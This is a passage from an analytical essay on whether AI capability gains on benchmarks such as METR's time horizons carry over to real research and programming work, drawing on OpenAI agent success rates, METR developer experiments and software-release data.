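where σ is the logistic function and t the human time in minutes. With a = 6 and b = 1, as in the earlier example, the horizons are:

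| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 24 |
| 10% | 55 | 15 |
| 15% | 50 | 9 |
| 19% | 46 | 3 |
| 20% | 45 | None |

If agents fail a modest share of tasks regardless of length, their 50% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) barely changes, but their 80% horizon shortens sharply. A share just under 20% would be enough by itself to explain a 33-fold gap between the two horizons. Nobody has published the real share, but at OpenAI, agents' success rate tops out at 79% even on monitoring jobs, which they handle well.

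The objection can't explain slow growth. In this formula, an improvement that doubles the horizon on possible tasks doubles every figure in the table, whatever the share of impossible tasks. The 80% horizon would lag only if that share were rising, for instance because researchers were making vaguer requests. That is possible, which is another reason to trust the 50% horizon more when judging the pace of progress.

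The two measures also define success differently. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so a model that finishes one alone has fully succeeded. OpenAI's unaided rate excludes every job where the researcher stepped in, even if only to make one useful remark. The September post found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. If that were still true in October, the 35% unaided rate would mean that agents and researchers together succeeded more than 70% of the time. Such an agent would be a valuable assistant but still far from able to replace the researcher supervising it.

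Naam's charts are therefore good evidence that METR's time horizons don't describe a working day at an AI company. They are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because they cover only a few months, one demanding success rate and a changing mix of tasks.

### Programmers with and without AI

Success rates don't measure whether people get more done. METR ran the best-known experiment on this in early 2025. It recruited experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, had them list their tasks in advance, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. OpenAI's o3, which came out during the experiment, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. So AI could pass long software tests at a time when it was slowing these developers down.

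The result was soon out of date, and METR's attempt to update it had problems. In a February note, METR (2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

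METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

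Holding tasks back can make the measured gain much smaller than the true one. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to 2 hours and the other seven to 9. Across all ten, AI saves 31% of the time. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%. The better AI gets, the more tasks people will hold back, so an experiment of this design can show a steady small gain while the true gain grows. Reading the 4% as a sign that coding tools had stalled would ignore this effect.

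Another problem is that programmers who run several agents at once can't say how long each task took, because they work on something else while they wait. METR called its data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

Data on what programmers produce can be collected without recruiting volunteers. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A simple reading is that writing code was never most of the work. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had taken about 36% of the effort behind each release. The rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading people to use it, and most of that is hard to check automatically.

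Alternatively, the 180% may overstate the gain in coding, because programmers with agents may produce more changes of less value. If the bottleneck is the other 64% of the work, even perfect coding agents would raise releases by only about another 20%, but if the extra changes add little value, better agents could still bring a bigger gain.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of rapid-takeoff forecasts, bases his expectations for AI research on the software industry. He notes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and the benefit to their users is unclear. He expects the same when AI companies hand over nearly all their tasks to AI, because people will still have to do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

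OpenAI's researchers give a middling estimate. EconoTimes reports a survey in which they were asked, hypothetically, what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. If research output depends equally on computing power and labour, as in the earlier example of a hiring freeze, these answers imply that agents make a team about 1.2 to 1.3 times as productive. Usage figures give a very different impression. The typical researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. People's guesses about what they would give up are unreliable, but they at least concern the research itself rather than the volume of code.

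### Telling a plateau from a spread

The first place to look for a plateau in gains on checkable tasks is METR's doubling time on its new suite, whose tasks are long enough to avoid saturation for a while. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7 or more and stayed there for most of a year, that would be a plateau in that kind of work. Gains in real work would not necessarily level off at once, because companies and their staff would still be learning to use the models they had.

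For the same reason, a shrinking gap between benchmarks and real work is ambiguous. The gap can close because agents are getting better at messy tasks or because benchmark scores have stalled and everyone else is catching up. The separate measures have to move in particular ways:

| Measure | Reading in late 2026 | If checkable gains plateau | If gains spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Doubling takes much longer | Doubling stays fast |
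| OpenAI agents writing code to run and serve models | 25% succeed without help | Little change after a lag | Rises towards the 79% for monitoring |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR staff find useful | None | None | Some, and more with each generation |
| Software releases | Up 30%, with coding up as much as 180% | Both level off | Releases grow as fast as coding |

Another sign that gains are spreading beyond checkable tasks would be researchers delegating more high-level planning to agents. In the September post, OpenAI found that such planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, while people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A growing share would be weak evidence unless agents' success rate on planning tasks also held up.

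Naam's ratio would be a good measure if someone calculated it regularly, because a constant error in METR's human timings would not affect its trend. If benchmark horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and OpenAI's 80% horizon keeps growing as it seemed to between March and October, the ratio will rise from 33 to more than 200 within a year. If the 80% horizon instead grows as fast as the 50% one did, the ratio will roughly double. If the ratio stayed near 33 while both horizons kept rising, that would show that gains were reaching real research as quickly as they reached the tests. To track the ratio properly, OpenAI would have to recalculate its old figures each time it changed its method, as it did for March, and Google and Anthropic would have to publish theirs.
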